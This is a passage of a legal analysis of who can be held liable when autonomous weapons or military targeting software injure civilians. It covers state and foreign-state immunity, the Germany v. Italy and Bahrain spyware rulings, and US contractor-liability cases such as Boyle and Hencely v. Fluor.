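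The Dutch government has apologised for the civilian deaths in Hawija but maintains that the attack was lawful. According to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026), the defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, again refused voluntary payments to individual victims on 25 June 2026. The lawsuit over liability was still pending. The state has treated bombings of the wrong target differently. In March 2026 it apologised and offered compensation for an attack on university housing in Mosul that killed seven civilians after the pilots received incorrect American intelligence (Prakken d'Oliveira's *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul*).

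If a Dutch claim over an autonomous weapon failed, it would most likely fail for lack of proof. If Dutch forces used an ally's targeting software without access to its training data or test results, the state would be in a position similar to its current one over Hawija. It could say that the software had passed its tests but might be unable to show a judge the results. If Dutch courts accept secrecy as an excuse, victims will lose out because of an agreement between allies. If the courts instead hold the missing evidence against the state, governments will have a reason to demand access before they use such software.

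Victims must also identify the state that attacked them. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Iraqi bombardment victims vs The Netherlands*, two Iraqis believe that a coalition strike hit them in the desert in January 2015. They repeatedly asked the Netherlands to clarify its role, without success.

### Israel

Israel has the broadest exemption of the four countries. A 1952 statute on civil wrongs exempts the state from liability for a "warlike action" by its armed forces. The statute did not originally define the term. In the Bani Ouda case of 2002, the Supreme Court read it narrowly and held that not everything soldiers do in the occupied territories is warlike. Judges had to decide whether an action involved the special risks of combat, based on factors such as its purpose, its location and the threat to the soldiers.

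The legislature has since widened the exemption several times. In 2002 it added operations against terrorism in which there was a danger to life or limb. In 2005 it excluded most claims from areas the defence minister had declared conflict zones, even if the injury had nothing to do with fighting. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in 2006 because it protected the state from claims over ordinary policing and even traffic accidents. A 2012 amendment removed the requirement of danger, so an operation against terrorism is now exempt if it is combative in nature, judged by factors such as its purpose and location.

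The exemption can cover mistakes, as it did in the case of Izzeldin Abuelaish, a Palestinian doctor. In January 2009, Israeli tank shells hit his home in Gaza and killed three of his daughters and a niece. The army said its soldiers had mistaken figures in the house for enemy spotters. Israel's Supreme Court dismissed his final appeal in 2021 because the shelling was a warlike action. Judge Reinhardt reasoned similarly about the Iran Air flight, relying on the military purpose of the action despite the error.

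A separate Israeli rule bars claims by most residents of territory that the government has declared hostile, whether or not the action that harmed them was warlike. The government has applied the rule to Gaza since July 2014. In November 2014, Israeli soldiers shot Attiya Nabahin, who was 15, near his home in Gaza and left him paralysed. Israel's Supreme Court rejected his challenge to the rule in 2022.

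A farmer in Gaza would therefore lose because the state is immune, whether a soldier or a machine had selected him as the target. A West Bank resident injured by an automated gun at a checkpoint would have a better argument, because guarding a checkpoint can be closer to policing than to combat. But for many claims from the occupied territories, the statute requires written notice within 60 days and a lawsuit within two years, which leaves the injured person little time to discover that software was involved.

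## Can victims sue a foreign state in their own courts?

If the state that launched the drone will not let the farmer sue it in its own courts, he can try the courts of his own country, where the drone shot him. The obstacle is foreign state immunity. Its exceptions vary by country, and lawmakers wrote few of them with weapons in mind.

### Trade, traffic accidents and soldiers

Many courts once gave foreign states absolute immunity, so nobody could sue a foreign government without its consent. This became hard to defend when governments started running railways, shipping lines and trading companies. Most countries moved to "restrictive" immunity, which protects a state's sovereign acts but not its commercial dealings or other acts that a private person could perform. The United States put this into a statute in 1976 and the United Kingdom in 1978. Russia kept absolute immunity until it passed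 a new law in 2015, and China did so until 2023.

Restrictive immunity alone does little for people injured by weapons, because firing a missile is plainly a sovereign act. By contrast, a German court once heard a claim against Denmark over careless driving by its state railway's bus service, because private companies run buses too.

The territorial tort exception is more useful. It removes immunity for death, injury or property damage that a foreign state causes in the country where the victim sues. It was originally aimed at traffic accidents, but most statutes that contain it don't distinguish between sovereign and private acts. In 1980 a US court relied on it to hear a claim against Chile, whose agents had killed a former Chilean ambassador, Orlando Letelier, with a car bomb in Washington.

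Many countries restore immunity for foreign armed forces through a further exception. The European Convention on State Immunity, a 1972 treaty with eight parties, does not affect a state's immunity for its troops abroad, in peace or war. The British statute does not apply to foreign forces while they are in the United Kingdom, so judges there still ask whether the act was sovereign. Allies often handle such claims through treaties instead. Under NATO's agreement on visiting forces, someone injured by a foreign army's truck can usually claim from the host government, and the two governments share the cost.

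### Germany v. Italy

The main international ruling on lawsuits over the acts of a foreign state's armed forces concerns German crimes in Italy during the Second World War. In June 1944 German troops killed 203 civilians in Civitella and two nearby villages in reprisal for the deaths of four soldiers. German forces also deported Italians, including Luigi Ferrini, to forced labour in Germany. In 2004 Italy's highest civil court let Ferrini sue Germany, and other victims then sued too.

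In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled for Germany against Italy by twelve votes to three. Italy had argued that the territorial tort exception removed Germany's immunity for the crimes committed on Italian soil. The Court held that a state keeps its immunity for what its armed forces do on another state's territory "in the course of conducting an armed conflict". National courts had almost always granted immunity in such cases, and no state had told the drafters of the UN's 2004 convention on immunity that the law was otherwise. The Court did not decide whether customary law contains a territorial tort exception for sovereign acts in general.

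Italy also argued that a state loses its immunity when it commits grave crimes. Nobody disputed that the acts were crimes, but the Court found no support for such a rule in state practice. The rule would also create a practical problem, because a court has to decide on immunity before it hears the evidence. If an allegation of war crimes were enough, a claimant could remove the immunity just by making one.

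Italy's strongest argument was that the ban on such crimes is *jus cogens*, a rule so fundamental that no ordinary rule can override it. The Court replied that immunity does not conflict with the ban, because immunity only determines which courts may hear a claim and does not make the conduct lawful. This is logically sound, but it assumes that victims can bring their claims elsewhere. The Italian victims' claims had already failed in Germany, and the Court held that a state keeps its immunity even when victims have no other remedy.

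Under the ruling, international law requires the farmer's own courts to dismiss his claim if the drone belonged to foreign armed forces fighting a war in his country. This applies whether a soldier or the software selected him as a target.

### Courts that refused to follow

Italy's parliament passed a law to comply with the ICJ's judgment, but the Italian Constitutional Court struck it down in October 2014. The court accepted the ICJ's interpretation of international law as final, but held that the immunity rule could not enter Italian law where it would leave victims of war crimes and crimes against humanity with no court to hear their claims, because the constitution guarantees judicial protection of fundamental rights. Italian courts then resumed ruling against Germany, which put Italy in breach of its international obligations.

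Courts in a few other countries have denied immunity to foreign forces. In 2021 Brazil's Supreme Court allowed relatives to sue Germany over a fishing boat that a German submarine had sunk off the Brazilian coast in 1943. In 2021 and 2023 courts in Seoul ordered Japan to compensate women whom its forces had held in sexual slavery. In April 2022 Ukraine's Supreme Court let a widow sue Russia over her husband's death in the fighting in eastern Ukraine. It reasoned that immunity rests on the equality of states, so a state that attacks another country's sovereignty cannot claim immunity in that country's courts. Ukrainian courts have since given many judgments against Russia.

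The states that lost these cases have rejected the rulings. Japan refused to take part in the Korean cases and called the judgments a violation of international law. Ukraine's allies have focused on the Register of Damage and the planned claims commission, and have not generally opened their own courts to Ukrainian victims' claims. Many of them station troops abroad and would not want foreign judges to apply the same reasoning to them.

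Custom can change when enough states depart from a rule and others accept the departures. So far the departures are too few, and the protests too firm, to show that the rule has changed. But in 2012 the ICJ relied on the "almost complete absence" of contrary judgments, and that description is less accurate today.

### Spyware controlled from abroad

No court appears to have decided whether a foreign state is immune when an autonomous weapon crosses a border and injures someone. The closest cases concern spyware, which also causes harm in one country while the people responsible are in another. American and British judges have reached opposite results in these cases.

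In the American case, an Ethiopian-born US citizen living in Maryland sued under the pseudonym Kidane. He alleged that an email attachment he opened in late 2012 or early 2013 installed FinSpy, a surveillance program sold only to governments, and that the program recorded what his family did on the computer and communicated with a server in Ethiopia.

The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case in 2017. Judge Henderson explained in *John Doe v. The Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* that the US exception applies only if the "entire tort" occurs in the United States, including the act that leads to the injury. In this case, people outside the United States had written the program, sent it and formed the intention to spy. Kidane cited the Letelier case and another in which two gunmen, allegedly directed by a Taiwanese admiral, had killed a man in California. Henderson replied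 that the killers' actions in the United States were wrongful regardless of anything done abroad.

A foreign state therefore loses its immunity if it sends an assassin but may keep it if it sends software. The statute doesn't clearly require this result. It expressly requires the injury to occur in the United States, but not the wrongful act. Judges based the "entire tort" rule partly on the legislative history and partly on a neighbouring exception for commercial activity, which does mention acts abroad.

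Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi dissident living in England, brought the first spyware case there in which a state claimed immunity. According to Lawfare, he alleged that Saudi Arabia had infected his phone with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, and had arranged a physical attack on him. The High Court refused Saudi Arabia immunity in 2022. Saudi Arabia later stopped defending the case, and in 2026 the court ruled in his favour without a trial.

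The UK Supreme Court settled the point for British courts on 27 July 2026, by three votes to two. Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, two Bahraini activists living in the United Kingdom, allege that Bahrain's agents used FinSpy to monitor them from 2011 and that they suffered psychiatric injury when they found out in 2014. Bahrain denies this. The judges assumed the allegations were true only to decide on immunity, so the activists still have to prove their case.

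The British statute removes immunity for injury "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". In *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026), the majority (Lloyd-Jones, Hamblen and Simler) held that hacking a computer in the United Kingdom is an act there, even if the hacker is in Bahrain. The European Convention requires the person who caused the injury to have been in the country at the time. Parliament knew of this requirement when it left it out, and the majority concluded that the omission was deliberate. The majority also noted that the British statute refers to "an" act, whereas the American one refers to "the" act.

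Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought that people act only where they are. If someone on the Scottish bank of the River Tweed shoots a person on the English bank, in his view the shooting takes place in Scotland and only its effect is in England. He could see no principled way to separate acts from effects once a court accepts that people can act somewhere they are not. He also thought the ruling put the United Kingdom in breach of international law.

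The majority's reading of the statute is more convincing, since Parliament could easily have copied the Convention's requirement. Leggatt's point about international law is harder to answer. Lloyd-Jones and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had shown them a case from any country in which a court had exercised jurisdiction when the foreign agent was outside that country. The commentary on the UN convention says that the convention's tort exception does not cover shooting across a border, though the convention is not yet in force. The majority replied that there was at least a reasonable basis for thinking that customary international law allowed the British rule.

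### A drone launched from abroad

Suppose a foreign intelligence service launches an armed drone from its own territory in peacetime, and the drone kills a pedestrian in the victim's home city.

If a foreign state's drone harms people in London while someone abroad is steering it, the state would probably not be immune. Lloyd-Jones and colleagues considered almost the same example, in which an official abroad uses a drone to plant and detonate a bomb. They thought it would be arbitrary to grant immunity for that murder but not for the same murder by agents at the scene.

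An autonomous drone is a slightly harder case. The majority compared a hacker to someone working inside the victim's computer, and a pilot who steers a drone through London is doing something similar. A crew that launches a drone and leaves it to find a target finishes its part before the drone crosses the coast, which is more like firing a bullet over the Tweed. But the judgment defines an act to include one done by "mechanical, electrical or other automated or remote means", which seems wide enough to cover a drone that selects its own target, provided the attack is attributable to the state.

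If the city is Washington, the state would probably be immune whether or not the drone was autonomous, because people programmed and launched it abroad. The victim's family could cite an earlier remark by the same appeals court that a bomb or a package of anthrax sent from abroad would inflict its injury entirely in the United States. But Henderson noted that the remark was not binding and declined to apply it to spyware. The family would have a stronger case if agents had launched the drone from a van in Virginia, because that would resemble Letelier's case.

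An error by the drone could weaken the American claim further. The US statute restores a foreign state's immunity for discretionary functions, much as the Federal Tort Claims Act does for the US government. The lower court in Kidane's case held that this immunity could not protect Ethiopia because he alleged a serious crime, according to Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016). If a software fault caused the drone to kill the wrong person, there might be no crime, and the foreign state could argue that its choice of software was a discretionary policy decision.

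The British statute excludes foreign armed forces only "while present in the United Kingdom". If foreign soldiers shot someone in London, the exclusion would apply and their state would probably be immune. Oddly, it might not apply if they sent a drone from abroad, unless a court treated the drone itself as part of the forces present. Lord Burrows, the other dissenter, thought this gap showed that Parliament had never meant to cover agents who stay abroad. If the two countries were at war, allowing the claim would also conflict with the ICJ's 2012 ruling, and Lloyd-Jones and colleagues did not decide what a British court should do in that case.

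Neither approach helps the fisherman, because the drone shot him on the high seas. During the Falklands War in 1982, Argentine aircraft bombed an oil tanker, the *Hercules*, in international waters, and the companies that owned and chartered it sued Argentina in New York. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that Argentina was immune because the damage had not occurred in the United States.

### The exception for state sponsors of terrorism

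Since 1996, US law has removed immunity from the few states that the US government designates as sponsors of terrorism, if they commit or materially support acts such as torture, hostage-taking or "extrajudicial killing". The injury can happen anywhere in the world, but the victim or claimant must be a US citizen, a member of the US armed forces, or a US government employee or contractor. Courts can award punitive damages. Iran has been designated since 1984, and US courts have ordered it to pay tens of billions of dollars, mostly in cases it did not defend.

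An American soldier wounded by a bomb that Iran supplied can sue Iran, although the Feres rule would stop the same soldier from suing the United States over a faulty American drone. The families of the children killed in Minab have no equivalent claim in a US court. An American injured abroad by an ally's drone cannot use the terrorism exception against that ally, because the ally is not on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism.

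Supporters can argue that the exception gives victims a remedy against governments that would otherwise never agree to pay, and puts pressure on those governments. Libya paid $1.5 billion in 2008 and Sudan $335 million in 2020 to settle claims by American victims, and Congress restored their immunity in return. But a victim's rights then depend on diplomacy rather than on what happened to them. Other states can also copy the exception. Iran lets its citizens sue the United States, and in 2023 a court in Tehran ordered the US government to pay almost $50 billion for killing General Qassem Soleimani in a drone strike. The Minab families could probably get a judgment in Iran too, but the United States would not pay it.

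The exception also fits deliberate attacks better than errors, because an extrajudicial killing must be deliberate. A 2016 statute, the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act, covers some terrorist attacks in the United States even if the foreign state acted elsewhere, but it excludes mere negligence and acts of war. An attack by a drone that misclassified a shovel as a rifle would probably fall outside both laws.

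Canada has a similar exception, and a case there shows that the outcome can depend on whether a court accepts that the harm was a mistake. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. Iran said that an air-defence operator had mistaken it for a cruise missile. An Ontario judge found that the attack was intentional and an act of terrorism, and awarded C$107 million to the families of six victims. Iran did not take part, so nobody tested the evidence that the attack was intentional.

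### Collecting the money

A state that loses its immunity from suit usually keeps a separate immunity for its property. Under the British statute, a claimant can generally enforce a judgment only against property that the state uses for commercial purposes. Embassies, warships and most central bank reserves are exempt. The High Court awarded Al-Masarir more than £3 million, but if Saudi Arabia does not pay, he will have to find commercial assets to seize.

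Taking the judgment to another country may not help. American victims of terrorist attacks asked an English court to enforce their US judgments against Iran. Lloyd-Jones and colleagues recount that the judge asked whether an English court could have heard such claims itself, and found that in all but one case every relevant act had taken place in the Middle East, not in the United States. The US exception to state immunity covers attacks anywhere in the world, but the British one does not.

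Governments can make it easier for victims to collect. In 2012 Congress passed a law that let more than 1,000 victims of Iranian-backed attacks collect about $1.75 billion in bonds held in New York for Iran's central bank, and the US Supreme Court upheld the law in 2016. Congress has also set up a fund that pays part of what courts have awarded against designated states, financed largely by penalties on companies that break sanctions.

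Relatives of the Greek villagers whom German troops massacred at Distomo in 1944 won a judgment against Germany in Greece, but the Greek justice minister refused to let them enforce it. They took it to Italy, where they obtained a legal charge over Villa Vigoni, a German-owned cultural centre near Lake Como. The ICJ held in 2012 that the charge also violated Germany's immunity, because Germany was using the villa for a public purpose and had not agreed to it.

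After the Constitutional Court's 2014 ruling, Italian claimants tried to force the sale of German cultural and educational buildings in Rome. Germany sued Italy at the ICJ again in April 2022. Italy responded by creating a fund of about €55 million for victims of Nazi crimes and ending the enforcement proceedings against German property. The Constitutional Court accepted this arrangement in 2023, so Italian taxpayers now fund the compensation for crimes committed by German forces.

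## Can victims sue the company that supplied the system?

When the state that fired is immune, victims often sue the company that made the weapon or software. A company has no sovereign immunity of its own and can usually pay damages. In many US states a manufacturer is also strictly liable for a defective product, but the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) does not allow strict liability claims against the government.

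Victims' suits against suppliers have often failed. The families of the sailors killed on the USS *Stark* and of the passengers killed on Iran Air Flight 655 both sued suppliers and lost. Judges worry that a suit against a military supplier is indirectly a suit against the government, because the government may end up paying through higher prices and the court may have to examine the same military decisions. They have therefore protected suppliers through preemption, in which federal law or federal interests displace a US state's tort law. In 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed that protection considerably in a case that did not involve software.

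### The helicopter hatch

On 27 April 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the water pressure, and because other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

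In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal law can protect a supplier in Sikorsky's position, even though no statute provided this protection. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned from the FTCA's discretionary function exception. Choosing a design for military equipment often means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and the exception bars suits against the government over that choice. If people could sue the manufacturer instead, he argued, it would raise its prices or refuse to build the design.

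Under Boyle, a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three things are true:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The first two conditions ensure that an official considered the feature that caused the harm. Without the third, a supplier would have a reason not to disclose a danger, because it might lose the contract if it did.

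Scalia gave two examples of purchases that the defence would not normally cover. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can deliver that capacity and still include whatever safety features state law requires. If an official orders standard helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way their hatches open.

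Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that the government's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who had never noticed the defect. He also pointed out that contractors had lobbied Congress for such a defence without success. The first objection matters more for software, since an official can approve a model without understanding how it works. Clark (2025), in *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption*, suggests that Scalia's opinion is in tension with his view that judges should stick to legal texts.

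### Battlefield preemption

Lower courts later extended Boyle from the design of equipment to the behaviour of contractors' staff in war zones. The leading case concerned Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq where US forces held detainees. Iraqis alleged that interrogators employed by one contractor, CACI, and interpreters employed by another, Titan, had taken part in abusing them.

In *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the state-law claims by two votes to one. It relied on the FTCA's combatant activities exception, which it read as a policy of "eliminating tort concepts from the battlefield". Under this rule, which the court called "battle-field preemption", a claim failed if it arose from combatant activities in wartime, the contractor was integrated into those activities, and the military kept command authority.

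This went much further than Boyle, because the companies did not have to show that the military had approved what their employees did. Judge Merrick Garland objected in dissent that nobody claimed the military had authorised or instructed the abuse. The majority answered that lawsuits would force soldiers to give depositions and that the government could punish bad contractors itself. But the government had not brought criminal or contractual proceedings against either company.

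### The bomb at Bagram

In November 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan, as he walked towards a Veterans Day race. He killed five people and wounded 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, had confronted him before he could reach the crowd. The blast fractured Hencely's skull and left him permanently disabled.

Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a company that provided logistics there. Under a policy called "Afghan First", the military required its contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. The military had vetted and approved Nayeb despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. But Fluor was responsible for supervising him and had to escort him whenever he left his work site.

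The Army's investigators mainly blamed Fluor. Fluor's supervisors disagreed about who was in charge of Nayeb. They let him borrow tools he did not need for his job, and he used them to build the bomb. On the day of the attack, nobody noticed for nearly an hour that he had not left the base.

Hencely could not sue the government, so he sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected his claim under the Saleh test. On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision, six to three.

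In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas began by observing that neither the Constitution nor any statute expressly barred the suit against Fluor. The Federal Tort Claims Act's exceptions do not apply to contractors. Congress can protect contractors when it wants to, as it did for those who carry out atomic weapons tests.

Thomas then explained that Boyle protects a contractor only if the government directed the conduct the victim is suing over. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans but not to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Fluor could have obeyed both its contract and South Carolina negligence law, just as the manufacturer of the air conditioner could.

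The combatant activities exception did not help Fluor either. It protects the military's conduct and decisions, so any similar protection for contractors could cover only conduct that can fairly be treated as the military's own. Thomas also rejected the argument that the Constitution rules out all such suits by giving war powers to Congress and the president. In 1804 the Court had held a Navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship during an undeclared war with France, even though he was following orders, because those orders exceeded the president's authority.

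Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the war powers barred the suit. Fluor had said it would blame the military, which was immune from suit and so would be an "empty chair" at trial. To decide who was at fault, a jury might have to consider whether officers should have let a former Taliban member onto the base. Lawyers could demand secret documents and question commanders. The court might also have to apply Afghan law, because the injury happened in Afghanistan.

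Thomas had the better argument on the facts of this case, because the Fourth Circuit had itself concluded that Hencely's claims would not require a court to judge whether military decisions were reasonable, and the Army had found that Fluor broke the rules. Alito's concern is stronger where no written rule separates the contractor's job from the military's.

#### What the ruling leaves open

The Court did not find Fluor negligent. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, and Hencely still has to prove his claim.

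The ruling also leaves Boyle in place, so suppliers keep their defence for designs that the government approved. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the decision displaces the battlefield preemption rulings of the Third, Fourth and D.C. Circuits. It is less clear what remains of the Ninth Circuit's protection for the companies that designed Aegis. That protection applied even if the government had not specified the alleged defect, which seems hard to reconcile with Hencely, although the companies might have won under Boyle anyway.

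The Court did not say exactly when conduct counts as authorised. Fluor's case was easy because the company had allegedly broken its instructions. A company that makes a choice its contract does not mention looks more like the air conditioner manufacturer, so it should be liable in principle. But contractors will argue that an official who knew about the choice and did not object had authorised it.

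### Al Shimari and Menocal

Three other former Abu Ghraib detainees sued CACI in 2008. Only two of their claims, both under the Alien Tort Statute, reached trial. In November 2024 a jury found CACI liable for conspiring in torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. Just Security reports that the jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, or $42 million in all, and that the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one on 12 March 2026.

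In June the Supreme Court ruled in Cisco Systems v. Doe that courts may not create new claims for violations of international norms under the statute. It left room only for claims that match a few offences recognised in the eighteenth century, including piracy. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) reports that the detainees then compared CACI to pirates. The Fourth Circuit rejected the comparison and ordered the case dismissed on 28 August, which undid the verdict. On 30 November the men asked the Supreme Court to restore it, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement by the group that represents them.

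Hencely makes it easier to sue a military contractor under ordinary tort law, while Cisco leaves almost no way to sue under international law. A foreigner injured by an American company's targeting software would now have a better chance claiming that the product was defective than that the company helped commit a war crime. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*, a proposal for how AI companies should control government uses of their systems, cites the Al Shimari verdict as a reason they might be liable, but it can no longer support that warning unless the Supreme Court revives the verdict.

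The other recent case is GEO Group v. Menocal, about a private immigration detention centre in Colorado. Detainees allege that GEO made them clean the building without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO relied on Yearsley, a 1940 case in which a company building dikes for the government washed away about 95 acres of a family's land. That company was not liable because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had only carried it out.

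GEO argued that Yearsley gave it immunity and wanted to appeal before trial. On 25 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held that Yearsley provides a defence, not an immunity, so a contractor whose Yearsley argument is rejected must wait until the trial court has finished before it can appeal. All nine justices agreed with the result. The ruling removes one source of delay for victims, and delay can be serious. The Center for Constitutional Rights counts more than 25 motions to dismiss and seven appeals in Al Shimari. The Yearsley defence also fails if the government's authorisation was illegal. A supplier sued over an allegedly unlawful strike might therefore have to argue that the government had legal authority for the strike, as well as that the supplier followed the government's instructions.

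### Who specified what a learned model does?

No court has applied these rules to a learned targeting model, so lawyers can only reason from cases about hatches, dikes and prison guards. Suppose a company sells an army the image-recognition model for the patrol drone, under a contract that requires the model to classify 98% of 10,000 test images correctly. The army runs the test, the model passes, and an officer approves it. The drone later misclassifies the farmer's shovel as a rifle and shoots him.

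Nobody specified that mistake. The company's engineers chose the training images and the method, and training produced the model's behaviour. The army specified a result, as the buyer of the air conditioner did.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how a model behaves in particular conditions. If 9,500 of the test images show daylight and 500 show dusk, a model that gets 99% of the daylight images and 79% of the dusk images right will score 98%, as will a model that gets 98% of each right. Both meet the contract, but the first gets about one dusk image in five wrong and the second one in 50. An approved accuracy target is therefore probably not a reasonably precise specification of the feature that injured the farmer. Even the court in Saleh would not have protected a company whose service contract prescribed results and let it decide how to achieve them.

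The company would have a much better defence if the army had seen the separate figure for dusk. The Boyle defence covers a design that the supplier developed, as long as officials considered and approved it. An officer might have accepted the weak performance at dusk because waiting six months for a better model would have left the patrols exposed. The defence exists to protect such trade-offs between safety and military need. Similarly, if the army chose how confident the model must be before the drone fires, it is largely responsible for errors that a stricter setting would have prevented.

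General rules on military AI would seldom be precise enough. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) quotes OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which refers to a directive requiring "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. The National Law Review notes that this directive and other general frameworks already shape defence contracts, even those without specific AI clauses. But a duty to test a model does not determine how it should classify a man with a shovel. If the military buys a general-purpose model that the company also sells to banks and hospitals, the purchase looks even more like ordering a standard helicopter by model number.

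The military may also be unable to examine the design closely enough to approve it. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) calls the Pentagon's strategy for acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems conflicted, after a disagreement with Anthropic became a contract dispute. A supplier that keeps its training data and methods secret from the military will find it harder to argue that officials considered them.

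#### Updates and warnings

The second condition, conformity, assumes that the product stays the same. A hatch that matches the drawings on delivery will still match them a year later. But if the company updated the model after the army approved it, the version that shot the farmer may not be the approved one. If the army retrained the model on its own images, the company can argue that the army caused the dangerous behaviour.

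The third condition requires a supplier to disclose the dangers it knows about, but not those it should have discovered. This gives a company some reason not to test its model at dusk, since it can't be blamed for withholding a result it does not have. The incentive is limited, because a company that fails the first condition has no defence anyway and may be negligent for not testing. A vague warning that the model can make mistakes should not satisfy the third condition, because every buyer knows that already and it does not help an officer decide whether to fly the drone in the evening.

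#### If the military removes the limits

Some suppliers restrict what customers may do with their models. Suppose the company had allowed the model to flag possible targets only if a human checked them, and the army removed that restriction so that the drone could fire by itself.

The army itself decided to remove the restriction, so a claim that challenges that decision would probably fail even after Hencely. The company could also argue under ordinary tort law that the army had misused or altered its product. But the restriction has to be relevant to the injury. If a human operator would have seen only the label "rifle" and approved the shot, the farmer can argue that the defect would have injured him anyway.

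A company that agrees to remove its limits has a weaker defence, because it can hardly call the new use unforeseeable. OpenAI's terms allow "all lawful purposes", though they bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. If a company warned in writing that the model was unsafe without human checks and the army went ahead, the warning would considerably strengthen the company's defence. The farmer would then have nobody to sue, since the supplier did what the law requires and the government is immune.

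The soldier shot by the patrol drone gains most from Hencely. Like Hencely, he cannot sue the government, but he could now sue the company even if the shooting happened in a war zone, unless the government had approved the defect. The farmer could also try to sue the company, though an American court might apply the law of his country. The fisherman's claim would come under maritime law, which is federal, so the argument that state law must give way does not apply straightforwardly. In Boyle, the justices left open whether the defence applies to deaths on the high seas.

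### The case against suing suppliers

The oldest objection is that the public pays in the end, because suppliers add the cost of lawsuits to their prices. This is probably true to some extent, although Scalia offered it as a prediction and cited no figures. But it is not obviously a reason to deny compensation, because without liability the injured person bears the cost. With higher prices, officials would also see what an unreliable model really costs, and a safer competitor might look cheaper.

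Suppliers can reply that they cannot always pass the cost on. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the government had made no implied promise to reimburse contractors for claims by third parties. According to Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996), Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the companies could not have insured against risks nobody knew about, or set their prices to cover them. A learned model may well carry unknown risks of this kind. A supplier can ask for an express promise of reimbursement in the contract, but a small company may not have the bargaining power to get one.

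If suppliers can neither insure the risk nor pass it on, some may stop selling to the military. Alito feared this, and quoted retired officers who warned that contractors would weigh commanders' needs against what a jury might later think. The majority answered that contractors already knew the risk, because in 2008 the Defense Department had told them not to expect the government's immunity to shield them from liability for their own actions. Under Hencely a contractor can also protect itself by following its instructions, though this is easier for a company that escorts workers around a base than for one whose product behaves in ways its engineers did not choose.

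Allowing these suits can also be unfair to the supplier. Under South Carolina's rules as Alito described them, Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the military was partly to blame, because the military is immune. An AI supplier could likewise have to pay for harm caused by an army's bad choice of threshold. But if the courts had barred Hencely's suit, a disabled soldier would have recovered nothing from a company the Army considered mainly responsible.

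The most serious objection is that judges would end up reviewing how the military fights. A court can check Fluor's conduct at Bagram against a written badge policy, but to judge a targeting model fairly it would need to know what data the army fed the model, what settings the army chose and what the operators saw. Palantir responded to the Minab strike by saying it was not responsible for the underlying data, which shows how quickly a supplier's defence can raise questions about the military's conduct. The government might then invoke the state secrets privilege.

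But the same objection would not justify protecting a supplier from every claim. A court could decide whether a company concealed a bad test result, or delivered a different version from the one the army approved, without judging whether the patrol was a good idea. West Virginia and 19 other states filed a brief supporting Hencely (State of West Virginia, 2025), and they reject the Saleh majority's view that states have no interest in such cases.

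## What do victims receive when no one is liable?

A farmer who cannot sue the United States and has lost his claim against the drone's manufacturer may still receive money from the US military. The Foreign Claims Act covers accidents outside combat. For harm in combat, a commander may offer an ex gratia payment, but the farmer has no legal right to one.

### Accidents outside combat

Congress passed the Foreign Claims Act in 1942 to keep good relations with people who live near American forces abroad. A typical claim concerns an army truck that hits a pedestrian. An inhabitant of a foreign country has two years to file, and a commission of one or more officers decides the claim, usually based on local law and custom. The military can pay up to $100,000 itself, and the Treasury pays any approved amount above that. The decision is final, so the claimant cannot appeal to a court.

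The act excludes claims that result "directly or indirectly" from an act of US forces in combat. In 2007 the American Civil Liberties Union published about 500 claim files, most of them from Iraq. In one case, soldiers shot a fisherman on the Tigris as he reached down to switch off his boat's engine. The Army refused to pay for his death because it counted the shooting as combat, but it paid $3,500 for his boat, net and phone, which thieves had taken after the boat drifted away.

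The exclusion has an exception that could cover some drone accidents. The military may pay for an accident or malfunction of an aircraft or its weapons that is only indirectly related to combat, if it happens while the aircraft is preparing for a combat mission or flying to or from one. A family might therefore qualify if a software fault made an armed drone fire on their farmhouse on its way back to base, but probably not if the same fault occurred while the drone was looking for targets.

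### Payments for harm in combat

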